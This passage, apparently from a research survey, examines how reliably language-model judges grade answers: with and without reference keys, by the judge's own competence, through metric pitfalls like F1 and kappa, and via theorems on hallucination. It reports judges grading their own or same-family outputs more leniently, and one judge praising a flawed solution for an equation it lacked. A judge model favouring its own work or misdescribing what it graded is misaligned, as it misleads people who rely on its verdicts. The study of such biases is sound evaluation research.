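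The human reference removed most of the difference between questions the judge had answered correctly and those it had not. GPT-4o reached 0.92 on the first group and 0.83 on the second, while Llama 3.3 reached 0.93 and 0.92.

The single-grading figures are harder to compare across groups. With a human reference, GPT-4o's kappa is higher on the questions it got wrong (0.81) than on those it got right (0.59). This is probably because chance agreement is high when most responses to a question are correct, so a few mistakes lower kappa a great deal. Within a group, single grading still leads to the same conclusion. On the questions a judge had got wrong, the human reference raised agreement by at least 0.47 for every judge.

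Yi 1.5 34B is a partial exception to the pattern. Without a reference, its pairwise kappa was only 0.31 on the questions it had answered correctly, and a human reference helped it about as much on those questions as on the others. Evidently, a model can answer a question correctly and still judge other answers to it poorly.

### Why an overall score can mislead

Krumdick and colleagues warn that overall statistics can hide how badly a judge does on the questions it can't answer, especially if it can answer most of the questions. In single grading without a reference, GPT-4o's overall kappa was 0.47, almost the same as its kappa on the questions it could answer, even though its kappa on the rest was only 0.16.

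In single grading, Phi 4's overall kappa rose from 0.27 without a reference to 0.47 with its own answer as the reference. Yet kappa barely changed within either of the two groups of questions, going from 0.48 to 0.47 in one and from 0.03 to 0.02 in the other.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 80 of 100 responses to easy questions are correct, but only 20 of 100 responses to hard ones. A judge that accepts 80% of responses at random, whatever the question, has a kappa of 0. A second judge randomly accepts 80% of responses to easy questions and 20% of responses to hard ones. Its overall kappa is 0.36, although it still can't tell correct from incorrect responses to the same question. Phi 4 may have changed in a similar way. On a hard question, its own wrong answer would differ from most of the responses, so it would reject more of them, and most of them would be wrong.

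This matters for anyone who uses a judge to compare models or to reward the better of several answers, because both uses require the judge to tell apart answers to the same question.

### A small judge with the key and a large one without

Qwen 2.5 7B is a small open model, and GPT-4o was one of the strongest models of 2024. On the questions each had failed, Qwen with a human reference had a pairwise kappa of 0.63, about twice the 0.30 that GPT-4o had without one. But the two figures come from different sets of questions, and the ones GPT-4o failed are probably harder on average because it is the better model.

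The overall figures for single grading avoid this problem because they cover the same responses for both judges. Without a reference, Qwen had a kappa of 0.24 and GPT-4o had 0.47. With the human reference, Qwen reached 0.63, only slightly below GPT-4o's 0.68. Giving the small model a reference therefore improved agreement more than replacing it with the large model.

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) offers a simple model of why the answer key matters so much. In this model, a judge without a key has to answer the question itself and compare the candidate answer with its own, which is right with probability c. The paper calls c the judge's competence and estimates it by having the judge answer the questions closed-book. The model covers only questions with a single right answer.

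Suppose a question has k possible answers and the judge picks the correct one with probability c, with its mistakes spread evenly over the k − 1 wrong ones. If the judge accepts a candidate answer only when it matches its own, it accepts a correct candidate with probability c and a wrong one with probability (1 − c) / (k − 1). With four options and c = 0.7, it accepts 70% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones. Giving the judge a correct reference answer in effect sets c to 1.

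In free text, k is very large, so a judge of this kind would hardly ever accept a wrong answer, and nearly all its mistakes would be false alarms. Real judges accept many wrong answers in free text, so they must be doing something else as well. They may give plausible responses the benefit of the doubt, or they may tend to make the same mistakes as the candidate model, which the assumption of evenly spread mistakes rules out.

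### Slightly wrong references and a judge's own answers

A wrong reference lowered the judges' miss rate but raised their false-alarm rate, because they rejected many correct responses that contradicted it. The prompt told them to do this, so the wrong reference is mainly to blame. A random reference did not have this effect, presumably because a judge can easily see that it is unrelated to the question. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a slightly wrong reference can be worse than an unrelated one or none at all. The judges sometimes did not follow the wrong reference, usually because they misread it, though GPT-4o occasionally overruled it.

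*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found similar harm in physics marking. Models marked students' answers with no solution, with a correct solution and with a deliberately false one. With the false solution, the models gave some correct answers almost no marks, but they still ranked answers fairly well. The correlation between the rankings of Google's Gemini and those of human markers was 0.845 without a solution and 0.744 with the false one. Someone who checked only the rankings could miss how far the marks had shifted.

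The quality of a reference seems to depend on whether it is correct, not on who wrote it. When the researchers used only GPT-4o answers that people had judged correct as references, most of the advantage of human-written references disappeared. Having experts check a model's draft answers may therefore be enough, and it is cheaper than having them write every answer. However, this increases the risk of bias, because judges graded their own responses more leniently when they had also written the reference.

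On average, the judges had a higher miss rate for their own responses than for other models' responses, with every kind of reference. The difference was largest when the judge had no reference or used its own answer as the reference, and smaller when it had a human reference. The study treats this as self-preference, a model's tendency to overrate its own work.

Missing knowledge could produce much of the same difference. A model's own wrong responses are all to questions it got wrong, but it can answer many of the questions that other models got wrong, which makes those errors easier to catch. So even a judge with no favoritism would miss more of its own errors. However, some of the difference remained when the judge had a correct human reference. Missing knowledge explains this less well, which suggests that the judges were also somewhat biased toward their own responses.

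### Are the failed questions simply harder to grade?

The questions a judge answers incorrectly may also be hard for anyone to grade. A finance question that GPT-4o gets wrong is likely to involve more steps, and the responses to it may differ in subtler ways. That difficulty alone could make judges less accurate on these questions, even if their ability to answer had no effect on their verdicts.

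The best evidence against this is how much the judges improved when given human references. Llama 3.3's pairwise kappa on the questions it had failed rose from 0.39 to 0.92, within 0.01 of its kappa on the questions it had answered correctly. The questions and responses had not changed, so nothing in them had prevented a reliable verdict. Some difficulty may remain for the weaker judges, because even with the human reference, Phi 4, Qwen and Yi scored 0.15 to 0.21 lower on the questions they had failed than on those they had answered correctly.

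One weakness in this argument is that the experts had graded with the same reference in view. A judge that compares a response with that reference will tend to agree with them even where the reference is wrong. The same advantage applies to questions the judge could answer, however, and there the human reference raised GPT-4o's kappa by only 0.14, compared with 0.53 on the failed ones. (A judge that starts at 0.78 also has less room to improve.)

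The judges also weren't just picking the response that looked most like the reference. The researchers tested that strategy using models that turn texts into lists of numbers and measure how close two texts are. The best of these reached a pairwise kappa of 0.35. Every language model in the study scored higher when given a human reference, even on the questions it had failed.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* compares giving a judge a reference answer with giving it a source text that contains the relevant knowledge. On questions with a single right answer, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither, 0.852 with the source, and 0.919 with the reference answer. The reference answer helped more partly because a correct response simply repeats it. With the source, the judge had to find the fact itself, and it still gained most of the improvement that the reference answer gave.

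These results make it unlikely that difficulty alone explains the pattern, but they don't show what kind of help the judges needed. The reference for the telephone lease supplies both the accounting rule and the worked arithmetic. A judge that improves with it may have lacked the rule, or may have known the rule and miscalculated. BFF-Bench mixes these two problems, so the drop from 0.78 to 0.30 doesn't measure missing facts alone.

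### Newer judges and solar-cell data

All five judges in the VERDICTS experiments date from 2024, and newer models can answer many more questions. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) tested a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 5.5, and two small open models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B.

The 755 questions concern perovskite solar cells, an experimental type. Some ask for a value from a single paper, and others for a count, a median or a trend across many papers. The researchers computed the right answers from a database of 45,441 device records, so the labels did not depend on anyone's opinion. Qwen3-14B then answered each question in six ways. In one, it relied on its own knowledge. In four, it received passages from the literature, chosen by different search methods, and in the sixth it could also query the database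 in SQL. Only 20.4% of the resulting 4,530 answers were correct.

The judges graded the answers under three conditions. In the first, they received the computed answer and a tolerance rule, such as "within 5%" for medians. In the second, they received the passages the answering system had retrieved, plus any database queries and their results. In the third, they had only the question and the answer being graded. The last row of the table shows a judge that rejects every answer.

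| Judge | Material given | Agreement with true labels | Kappa | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | answer key | 99.4% | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | retrieved material | 86.1% | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | none | 84.9% | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | answer key | 88.4% | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | retrieved material | 67.7% | 0.226 | 30.1% | 40.9% |
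| Qwen3-14B | none | 55.2% | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | answer key | 85.0% | 0.621 | 17.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | retrieved material | 70.5% | 0.248 | 25.6% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 49.2% | 0.112 | 58.0% | 22.4% |
| Rejects everything | none | 79.6% | 0 | 0% | 100% |

Opus agreed with the computed labels on 99.4% of answers with the key and 84.9% without it. Rejecting every answer would have scored 79.6%. Without the key, Opus accepted roughly 400 wrong answers and 640 correct ones, so nearly four in ten of the answers it accepted were wrong. Both Qwen judges did worse than rejecting everything.

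A small judge with the key again did about as well as a strong judge without it, this time with both grading the same answers. Qwen3-8B with the key agreed with the labels 85.0% of the time, against 84.9% for Opus without it, and had a slightly higher kappa. When all three models had the key, Opus made far fewer mistakes than either Qwen model, so comparing an answer with a key still takes some skill.

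Without a key, the judges made different kinds of errors. Opus rejected 30.7% of correct answers and accepted 11.1% of wrong ones, which is fairly close to the behavior of the judge that accepts only what it can confirm. Qwen3-8B accepted most of both the correct and the wrong answers.

Without the key, Opus accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers that came from the database, compared with 6–11% of the wrong answers based on retrieved text. Typical errors in the database answers were computing a mean where the question asked for a median, or using a filter that included the wrong kind of solar cell. The wording of an answer doesn't reveal such mistakes. Opus's miss rate on these answers fell to 26.0% when it could read the queries and their results, and to 0.8% with the key.

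These errors affected which system appeared to be best. With the key, Opus ranked all six systems correctly. Without it, Opus put two of the 15 pairs in the wrong order, and Qwen3-14B put seven in the wrong order, about as many as expected by chance. Both Qwen judges gave first place to the system that used no retrieval, although only 4.2% of its answers were correct. That system was Qwen3-14B answering from its own knowledge, so as a judge, Qwen3-14B was grading answers to questions it had almost always failed to answer correctly. It accepted 67.9% of the wrong answers. Qwen3-8B, which hadn't written them but belongs to the same family, accepted 91.3%.

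The experiment differs from VERDICTS in ways that limit the comparison. No model is likely to have memorized the median efficiency of a class of device across hundreds of papers, so a judge without the key often could not have known the answer. On comparisons and trends, Opus's kappa without the key was at most 0.09. A more knowledgeable model might do no better on such questions. Eight retrieved passages can't settle them either, which is probably why the passages hardly helped Opus.

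Without the key, a judge also lacked the tolerance rule, so it had to guess how close an answer must be and sometimes which devices the question covered. Some of the lost agreement may therefore come from unclear marking criteria. Han and colleagues also did not have Opus answer the questions, so they could not split its verdicts the way Krumdick and colleagues did.

Kranti and Vajjala (2026) found a similar pattern on more ordinary questions in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. They first measured what judges knew about a task and then added a reference answer to the prompts. In all three languages they studied, judges without a reference tended to accept incorrect answers. Adding one reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, though that was the most extreme result and not a typical one. Human labels on a subset of the answers generally supported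 the new verdicts. Kranti and Vajjala advise testing a judge on a sample with references before using it without them.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar effect with 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Removing the official answer from the marking guide made the judges' scores unreliable and too high. How much effort a judge put into grading mattered only when the answer was missing. The sample is small, but the result fits the view that a judge needs to reason more when it has to work out the answer itself.

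### Questions without a single right answer

The benefit of an answer key depends on the question having one checkable answer. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested 14 "decision models", fast models for making choices, on JudgeBench, a set of paired answers in which one is objectively correct. With a reference answer, eleven chose correctly 90.3–93.4% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from Claude Opus. But on a test of following precise instructions, one small model, Kev-4B, scored 28% with a reference and 50% with a checklist of requirements. Many different responses can satisfy an instruction, so a good one may look nothing like the reference.

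News summaries have the same problem. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a judge given only a correct reference summary had a balanced accuracy of 0.552, no better than its 0.565 with no reference. A fact missing from the reference summary may still be in the article.

Even short factual questions can have more right answers than the key contains. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, studied answers to trivia and search questions that had been marked correct or incorrect using lists of accepted answers. They had people look up the facts independently and estimated that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect were correct, and about 4% of those marked correct were wrong. Some of the lists were incomplete, and others were out of date.

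Judges that saw only these lists also gave low scores to correct answers that didn't match them. On one set of 26 such answers, their average scores were 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while judges with retrieved facts averaged 0.65 to 0.78. Feng and colleagues then built a grader that accepts any answer that matches the list and otherwise checks evidence from Wikipedia. On new answers, it took an average of 0.08 points off correct ones, compared with 0.20 for a yes-or-no judge that had only the list. It was also more lenient with wrong answers, giving them an average score of 0.07 instead of 0.03.

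## Eleven judges compared as answerers and as judges

The experiments with finance questions suggest that a judge is only as good as its own answers. If so, people could choose a judge by looking up which model answers the most questions correctly. *JudgeBench* (2024) offers some support for this. Models solved a set of problems and also judged pairs of answers to them, and each model was about equally accurate at both tasks, except in coding, where the models were better at solving than judging. But Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, found only a weak link between whether a judge answers a question correctly and whether it correctly judges another model's answer to it.

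The comparison covers 11 judges from Google, Meta and Mistral on 21 tasks with 100 questions each. Fourteen of the tasks are subjects from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions. Three are school mathematics, and the other four involve predicting which of two chatbot responses people preferred. Three weaker models (Ministral 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B) wrote the candidate answers. Each judge answered every question itself and, in a separate prompt without an answer key, decided whether each candidate answer was correct.

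The researchers then split the verdicts by whether the judge had answered the question correctly. The table gives the results for MMLU-Pro. F1 here treats "correct" as the positive class, whereas the FELM scores treat "incorrect" as positive. Excess acceptance, in percentage points, is the share of candidates the judge accepted minus the share that were right.

| Judge | F1, judge knew the answer | F1, judge did not | Excess acceptance | Partial correlation, ordinary judging | Partial correlation, self-reference |
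| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 88.8 | 32.7 | 20.0 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.8 | 35.3 | 11.5 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 89.3 | 36.8 | 16.8 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.6 | 38.1 | 11.1 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 88.4 | 43.8 | 15.7 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 86.4 | 54.9 | 17.2 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 88.4 | 46.8 | 15.6 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
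| Gemma 3 27B | 89.4 | 43.6 | 16.3 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 88.5 | 39.2 | 16.9 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 88.9 | 38.2 | 21.9 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 89.0 | 35.3 | 22.1 | 0.24 | 0.59 |

Every judge had a much higher F1 on the questions it had answered correctly. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, scored 90.8 on those and 35.3 on the rest. Lin and colleagues argue that this gap depends more on how many of the candidate answers were right than on what the judge knew, which would make it weaker support for the simple rule than it appears.

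### Why F1 exaggerates the gap

The judges tended to give the verdict "correct". Candidates were right more often on the questions that the judge got right, because an easy question is easy for both models. Together, these two facts can produce a large gap in F1 even if the judge's skill never changes.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right candidates and 50% of wrong ones. If 80 of 100 candidates are right, it accepts 72 right ones and 10 wrong ones. Its precision is 88%, its recall is 90% and its F1 is 0.89. If only 20 of the 100 are right, it accepts 18 right ones and 40 wrong ones. Recall is still 90%, but precision falls to 31% and F1 to 0.46. The judge distinguishes right candidates from wrong ones equally well in both cases, with a balanced accuracy of 70%.

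A judge with no skill could produce a gap like Gemini's. If about 83% of the candidate answers were right in one group of questions and 21% in the other, a judge that accepted everything would score 90.8 on the first group and 35.3 on the second, by the same formula as for flagging everything in FELM. Gemini 2.0 Flash was better than that, and was one of the few judges that caught wrong answers fairly well, but its two F1 scores don't show this.

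The same effect probably explains why, on the questions each judge had missed, Gemma 3 4B had the highest F1 in the table and Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest. Gemma has only 4 billion parameters and is unlikely to be the best judge of questions it couldn't answer. More likely, it missed many questions that the candidate models could answer, so more of the answers it judged on those questions were right.

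Judges commonly lean toward the verdict "correct". *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested judges on programming feedback for 366 incorrect high school programs. They accepted over 96% of valid outputs but caught under 25% of invalid ones. On MMLU-Pro, the three judges with the highest excess acceptance were Mistral Large 2, Mistral Medium 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Each belongs to the same family as at least one of the candidate models, which fits what Lu and colleagues found, that judges are lenient toward their own family. Lin and colleagues did not test whether this explains the excess acceptance.

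Excess acceptance also depends on how many candidates are right. The judge in the example above accepts 82% of candidates when 80% are right, an excess of 2 points, and 58% when 20% are right, an excess of 38 points. So the low excess of 1 to 7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, doesn't show that judges were stricter there. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a similar example. If a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, the share of answers it accepts overstates a model's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it above that.

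Comparing only answers to the same question keeps difficulty from affecting the result. *Competence, Not Accuracy* does this using AUC, the probability that a judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, where chance is 0.5. On factual questions, Claude Sonnet had an AUC of 0.855 over all pairs of answers but 0.735 over pairs answering the same question. About a third of its apparent advantage over chance therefore came from differences in difficulty between questions.

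### Partial correlation

Lin and colleagues dealt with the problem differently. For each question and candidate, they recorded whether the judge answered the question correctly (G), whether its verdict was right (J) and whether the candidate was right (A), each as 1 or 0. They then calculated the partial correlation between G and J, which measures how closely the two vary together after removing what A can predict about each of them. If r(G,J) is the ordinary correlation between G and J, the partial correlation is

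r(G,J | A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) · r(J,A)] / √([1 − r(G,A)²] · [1 − r(J,A)²]).

The partial correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship remains. Suppose the correlation is 0.4 between G and J, 0.4 between G and A, and 0.5 between J and A. The partial correlation is then (0.4 − 0.2) / √(0.84 × 0.75), or about 0.25, so part of the original correlation came from the candidate's correctness.

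The paper's main results cover 11 judges on MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and a writing task from MT-Bench, for a total of 33 combinations of judge and dataset. The partial correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of them and between 0.3 and 0.5 in the other eight. On MMLU-Pro, all 11 values were between 0.13 and 0.29. Lin and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to judge is largely independent of its ability to answer.

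That conclusion is too strong. Suppose a judge can answer 70% of the questions, and its verdicts are wrong on 10% of those and 30% of the rest. The correlation between G and J is then only 0.25, even though the judge errs three times as often on questions it can't answer.

A value below 0.5 doesn't prove that the link is weak, either. If a judge in the toy model is always right when it knows the answer and accepts 90% of candidates when it doesn't, its verdicts depend on knowledge as much as they can. When such a judge knows 70% of the answers and half of the candidates are right, the partial correlation is 0.68. When 80% of the candidates are right, it is only 0.48, because accepting an unfamiliar answer is then usually right. (Both figures assume that candidates are right equally often whether or not the judge knows the answer.) The judges on MMLU-Pro were well below both values, so they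 seem to have used their knowledge much less fully than this judge, though knowing the answer still helped them.

The correction for A is also incomplete, because two questions that a candidate model gets wrong can differ a lot in difficulty. A judge is more likely to fail on the harder one, both when answering it and when judging an answer to it, so some of the remaining correlation may come from difficulty.

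The link between answering and judging can be weak within each judge but strong across judges. A better model may judge more accurately on all questions, including those it answers wrongly, because it reads and reasons better. Lin and colleagues found that models that answered more accurately usually had a higher F1 as judges. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found the same with 15 models, using balanced accuracy and, where possible, equal numbers of right and wrong candidates. For problems of medium difficulty, the correlation between answering and judging was above 0.9. But on the MMLU-Pro questions that models answered correctly only 10–30% of the time, better answerers judged hardly any better.

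The model that answers more questions correctly is sometimes the worse judge. In *Competence, Not Accuracy*, Claude Haiku answered 63.3% of the factual questions correctly and Sonnet 56.7%, but Haiku's within-question AUC was 0.634 and Sonnet's was 0.735. Haiku was also the candidate model, so it was judging its own answers. The paper gives AUC as (1 + c − ρ) / 2, where c is the share of questions the judge answers correctly and ρ is the probability that its own answer matches a wrong candidate. Judging its own answers could therefore have lowered Haiku's AUC by raising ρ. If nothing else reduced the two models' scores, ρ would be about 0.37 for Haiku and 0.10 for Sonnet.

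### Using the judge's own answer as a reference

Like Krumdick and colleagues, Lin and colleagues gave each judge its own answers as references, a method called self-reference. This raised the partial correlation by about 0.35 on average over the 33 combinations, and the correlation then exceeded 0.5 in 22 of them. On MMLU-Pro the average increase was 0.29.

A higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean better judging, because it also rises if a judge gets worse on the questions it can't answer. Both things happened here. When the judge had the right answer, self-reference made it much better at catching wrong candidates. On MMLU-Pro, the judges' scores on these cases rose from between 0.46 and 0.75 to between 0.78 and 0.97. (The paper calls these scores F1 in one place and accuracy in another. On either reading, ordinary judging missed at least a quarter of the wrong answers to questions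 that the judge had answered correctly.)

The judge's scores fell when its own answer was wrong, as they mostly did in Krumdick and colleagues' pairwise grading. Judges often work out an answer for comparison even without self-reference, and this can do similar harm. Zhou and colleagues found a mistake in the judge's own solution in 39.1% of false alarms on hard problems.

Self-reference beat ordinary judging on MMLU-Pro only for judges that answered more than about half of the questions correctly. A short calculation shows why there should be such a threshold. Suppose a judge answers a share c of the questions correctly, and self-reference adds g points to its score on those questions but takes l points off on the rest. It helps overall if

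c · g > (1 − c) · l, or c > l / (g + l).

The threshold is 50% if the gain and the loss are equal, and 67% if the loss is twice the gain. This calculation treats the overall score as a simple average, which F1 is not. Lin and colleagues also expect the threshold to differ between datasets.

To apply the rule, one needs to know what share of the target questions the judge can answer, and a published benchmark score may be too high. In *Competence, Not Accuracy*, Claude Sonnet scored 84.0% on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond when the researchers counted only the questions it finished, and 62.6% when they counted unfinished ones as failures. It scored 54.7% on a newer set of hard science questions, which it was less likely to have seen in training. Someone relying on the 84.0% would think the judge was far above a threshold of 50%, when it may have been only just above it.

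### Knowledge that a judge has but does not use

The ordinary judging prompt already told the judge to solve the question itself before comparing answers. With self-reference, the judge solved the question without seeing the candidate answer, and the prompt then presented its solution as a reference answer. These changes made a large difference, which suggests that seeing the candidate can keep a judge from an answer it would otherwise have reached. The word "reference" may also have made the judge trust its own answer more. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a judge that first committed to its own answer accepted only 1.2% of wrong candidates, even with the candidate visible.

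Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, asked several models to choose the better of two responses. The models chose the worse one for 14.9% to 35.2% of the problems they had solved correctly themselves, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers supplied the true answer, all the models reached about 95% accuracy, so the models could compare a response with the correct answer once they had it.

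In one problem, the point (4, 7) is on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find the sum of the coordinates of a point that must be on y = f(x). The small model Qwen2.5-7B correctly worked out that f(8) = 2, which gives the point (8, 2) and the answer 10. But when it judged two responses to the same problem, it praised the one that answered 4 and criticized the one that answered 10.

Some of the "solved" problems were probably lucky guesses, since many were multiple-choice, and a model that guesses right once may not do so again. But guessing does not explain the example above well, because the model derived the answer. Training results also suggest that using knowledge in a verdict is partly a separate skill from solving the problem. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B misjudged 37.3% of the problems it could solve. Training that rewarded both a correct solution and a correct verdict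 lowered this rate to 21.1%, while training that rewarded only the solution raised it to 44.5%.

Lin and colleagues' judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer reasoning models seem to rely more on their own answers when judging. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine such models, including GPT 6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, on solving mathematics problems and grading solutions to them. Each model solved at least 94.7% of the problems and caught at least 97.4% of the solutions with wrong answers. The researchers then put obvious flaws into the reasoning but kept the right final answer. Accuracy on these solutions fell to 83.4% for Fable 5, the best of the nine, and to 51.6% for GPT 5.

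The models' written reasoning, or summaries of it, helps explain the drop. Often a model solved the problem itself, saw that the answers matched and then overlooked or excused the flaw. In one case the solution simply asserted that the answer was 20, citing an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". Astra gave it full marks and credited it with an equation that wasn't there. The researchers also tested four open models by replacing the internal activations produced by a right final answer with those produced by a wrong one. This often reversed the model's verdict, which is good evidence that the final answer influenced it.

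This habit works well for catching wrong answers to problems that a judge almost always solves, but it would work badly for facts that the judge gets wrong. A reasoning model's verdicts on facts may therefore depend more on its own answers than the 11 judges' verdicts did on theirs.

### How far the tasks test factual knowledge

Only the MMLU-Pro tasks test much factual knowledge, and many of their questions also require calculation. The questions are multiple-choice, so the right answer is among the options, which could help a judge recognize it. In the four preference tasks, the candidate answer is a verdict on which of two chatbot responses is better, and it counts as right if it matches what people preferred. A judge that gets such a question wrong may just have different tastes. Self-reference produced its highest partial correlation, 0.93, on the writing task, where the judge mostly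 had to compare another model's choice with its own.

The samples are also small outside MMLU-Pro. With 100 questions, a correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.2, so 0.25 is not clearly different from 0.35. The judges missed few GSM8K questions. On those, F1 was 0 for Llama 3.1 405B and 90.9 for Mistral Large 2, but with so few questions the difference is almost meaningless. The 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions give much more reliable results.

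The researchers deliberately chose candidate models that were weaker than most of the judges. This probably made the judges look better, since Zhou and colleagues found that errors by stronger models are harder to catch.

None of the tasks involves finding a false claim in a longer text, which is the task in FELM. Self-reference is easy to apply when there is one question with one answer. For instance, a judge could name the first woman to receive a PhD in computer science and compare that name with ChatGPT's answer. But a page of biography may contain dozens of claims, and someone would first have to turn each one into a question that the judge could answer without seeing the text.

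## Rare facts, and what a model can recognise but not recall

Lin and colleagues found only a weak link between answering a question and judging an answer to it. They counted a judge as knowing a fact if it could produce the answer, but a judge may need less than that. For example, a judge that can't recall that Mary Kenneth Keller was the first woman to receive a PhD in computer science might still choose her name over Barbara Liskov's when it sees both. A judge that can't choose between them might still recognise that it doesn't know the answer and decline to give a verdict.

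A closed-book judge is always given a candidate answer, so recognizing the truth could be enough. How much this helps depends on how many facts, especially rare ones, the model can recognize but not recall.

### Writing true statements and recognizing them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that connects the two abilities in base models. These models have learned to imitate a large body of text but haven't had the further training that turns them into assistants.

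Consider a finite set of plausible statements, divided into valid statements V and errors E, with sizes |V| and |E|. The training text is a sample from a source that contains only valid statements. After training, the model writes each statement with some probability, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to errors.

The researchers then define a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid statements drawn from the source, and half are errors picked at random, each equally likely. Nobody asks the model for a verdict. Instead, a fixed rule accepts a statement if the model would write it with a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. If err_iiv is the share of test items that this rule gets wrong, then

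err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ.

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of the source. A small δ is a mild form of calibration, which means a model's probabilities match actual frequencies. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after ordinary pretraining, because if it were large, the model could fit the text better just by scaling the probabilities of all the accepted statements up or down together.

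The proof treats the rule's two kinds of mistakes separately and then adds them up:

1. Each error that the rule accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The model writes that error with a probability above 1/|E|, or the rule would have rejected it. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to err as they do to err_iiv.
2. Suppose that the valid statements the rule rejects make up a share r of the source. They are then r/2 of the test, and the model gives all rejected statements together a probability of at least r − δ.
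3. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least r − δ − |V|/|E|, must go to errors.
4. Adding the errors from steps 1 and 3 gives the inequality.

Suppose the source gives a person's birthday but the training sample doesn't, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date then has a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date, including the right one. Since the right date makes up half of the test, err_iiv is 1/2, and since the rule accepts nothing, δ is 0. By the theorem, the model's error rate is at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, almost exactly the error rate of a blind guess.

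The bound is useful only when there are many more wrong answers than right ones. For a yes-or-no question, |V|/|E| is 1 and the inequality rules nothing out, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate version for multiple-choice questions.

### Facts that appear once

A second theorem estimates how many such gaps a model has. It covers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, where no pattern in the other facts helps to predict the answer. Let N be the number of training examples and s the share of them that give a fact found nowhere else in the training text. With a probability of at least 99%,

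err ≥ s − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

The argument uses an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the items in a sample occur exactly once, the next item has about a 20% chance of being new. So if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of further statements from the same source will be about people whose birthday was not in the text. A calibrated base model will produce dates for these people about as often as the source does, and nearly all of them will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues conclude that the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

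That figure holds for large amounts of text. With δ at 0, the formula gives a minimum of 18.9% for a billion birthday statements, but only 7.7% for a million.

In the theorem, the errors fall on facts that the model has never seen, and the facts seen once are used only to estimate how many unseen facts there are. The result therefore does not mean that models forget what they have seen only once. The researchers also describe a learner that memorizes every fact it sees, even once, and guesses evenly about the rest, with an error rate close to the minimum. A real model may also fail to retain some facts that it saw once, which would add to its errors.

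The proof implies that if the training text never gave a person's birthday, the true date could have been picked at random after training without changing the model. A judge therefore can't be expected to beat 50% on an even mix of true dates and random wrong ones. In the toy model from the first section, k is 0 for such facts, and a judge can miss fewer errors only by raising more false alarms.

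### A good classifier can be a bad writer

Rearranging the first inequality gives err_iiv ≤ (err + |V|/|E| + δ) / 2. If a calibrated model errs in 4% of what it writes, and wrong answers far outnumber right ones, the rule misclassifies at most about 2% of the test. A model that rarely errs when it writes can therefore be turned into a good classifier.

The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose a model gives the right birthday 10% of the time and one particular wrong date 90% of the time. The rule accepts both dates and correctly rejects the other 363. Because the accepted wrong date is only one of 364 errors, the rule gets 99.9% of the test right and δ is 0, even though the model usually writes the wrong date.

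The example also shows a danger in testing judges on random errors. This classifier accepts only one false date, but it is the one the model writes. A judge with the same false belief would pass the error nearly every time, despite its excellent score on random errors. Judges mostly read mistakes made by other models, and Kim and colleagues found that models often make the same mistakes.

The theorem also doesn't cover the verdict a judge gives when asked about a statement. The proof classifies a statement by whether the model's probability of writing it is above a cutoff, and a model may respond quite differently to "Is this true?" Other assumptions also simplify the result. It assumes that the training text contains no errors, which should make the bound too low if anything, and that all errors count equally, however serious they are. The theorem on arbitrary facts also assumes that there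 is only one way to write each fact.

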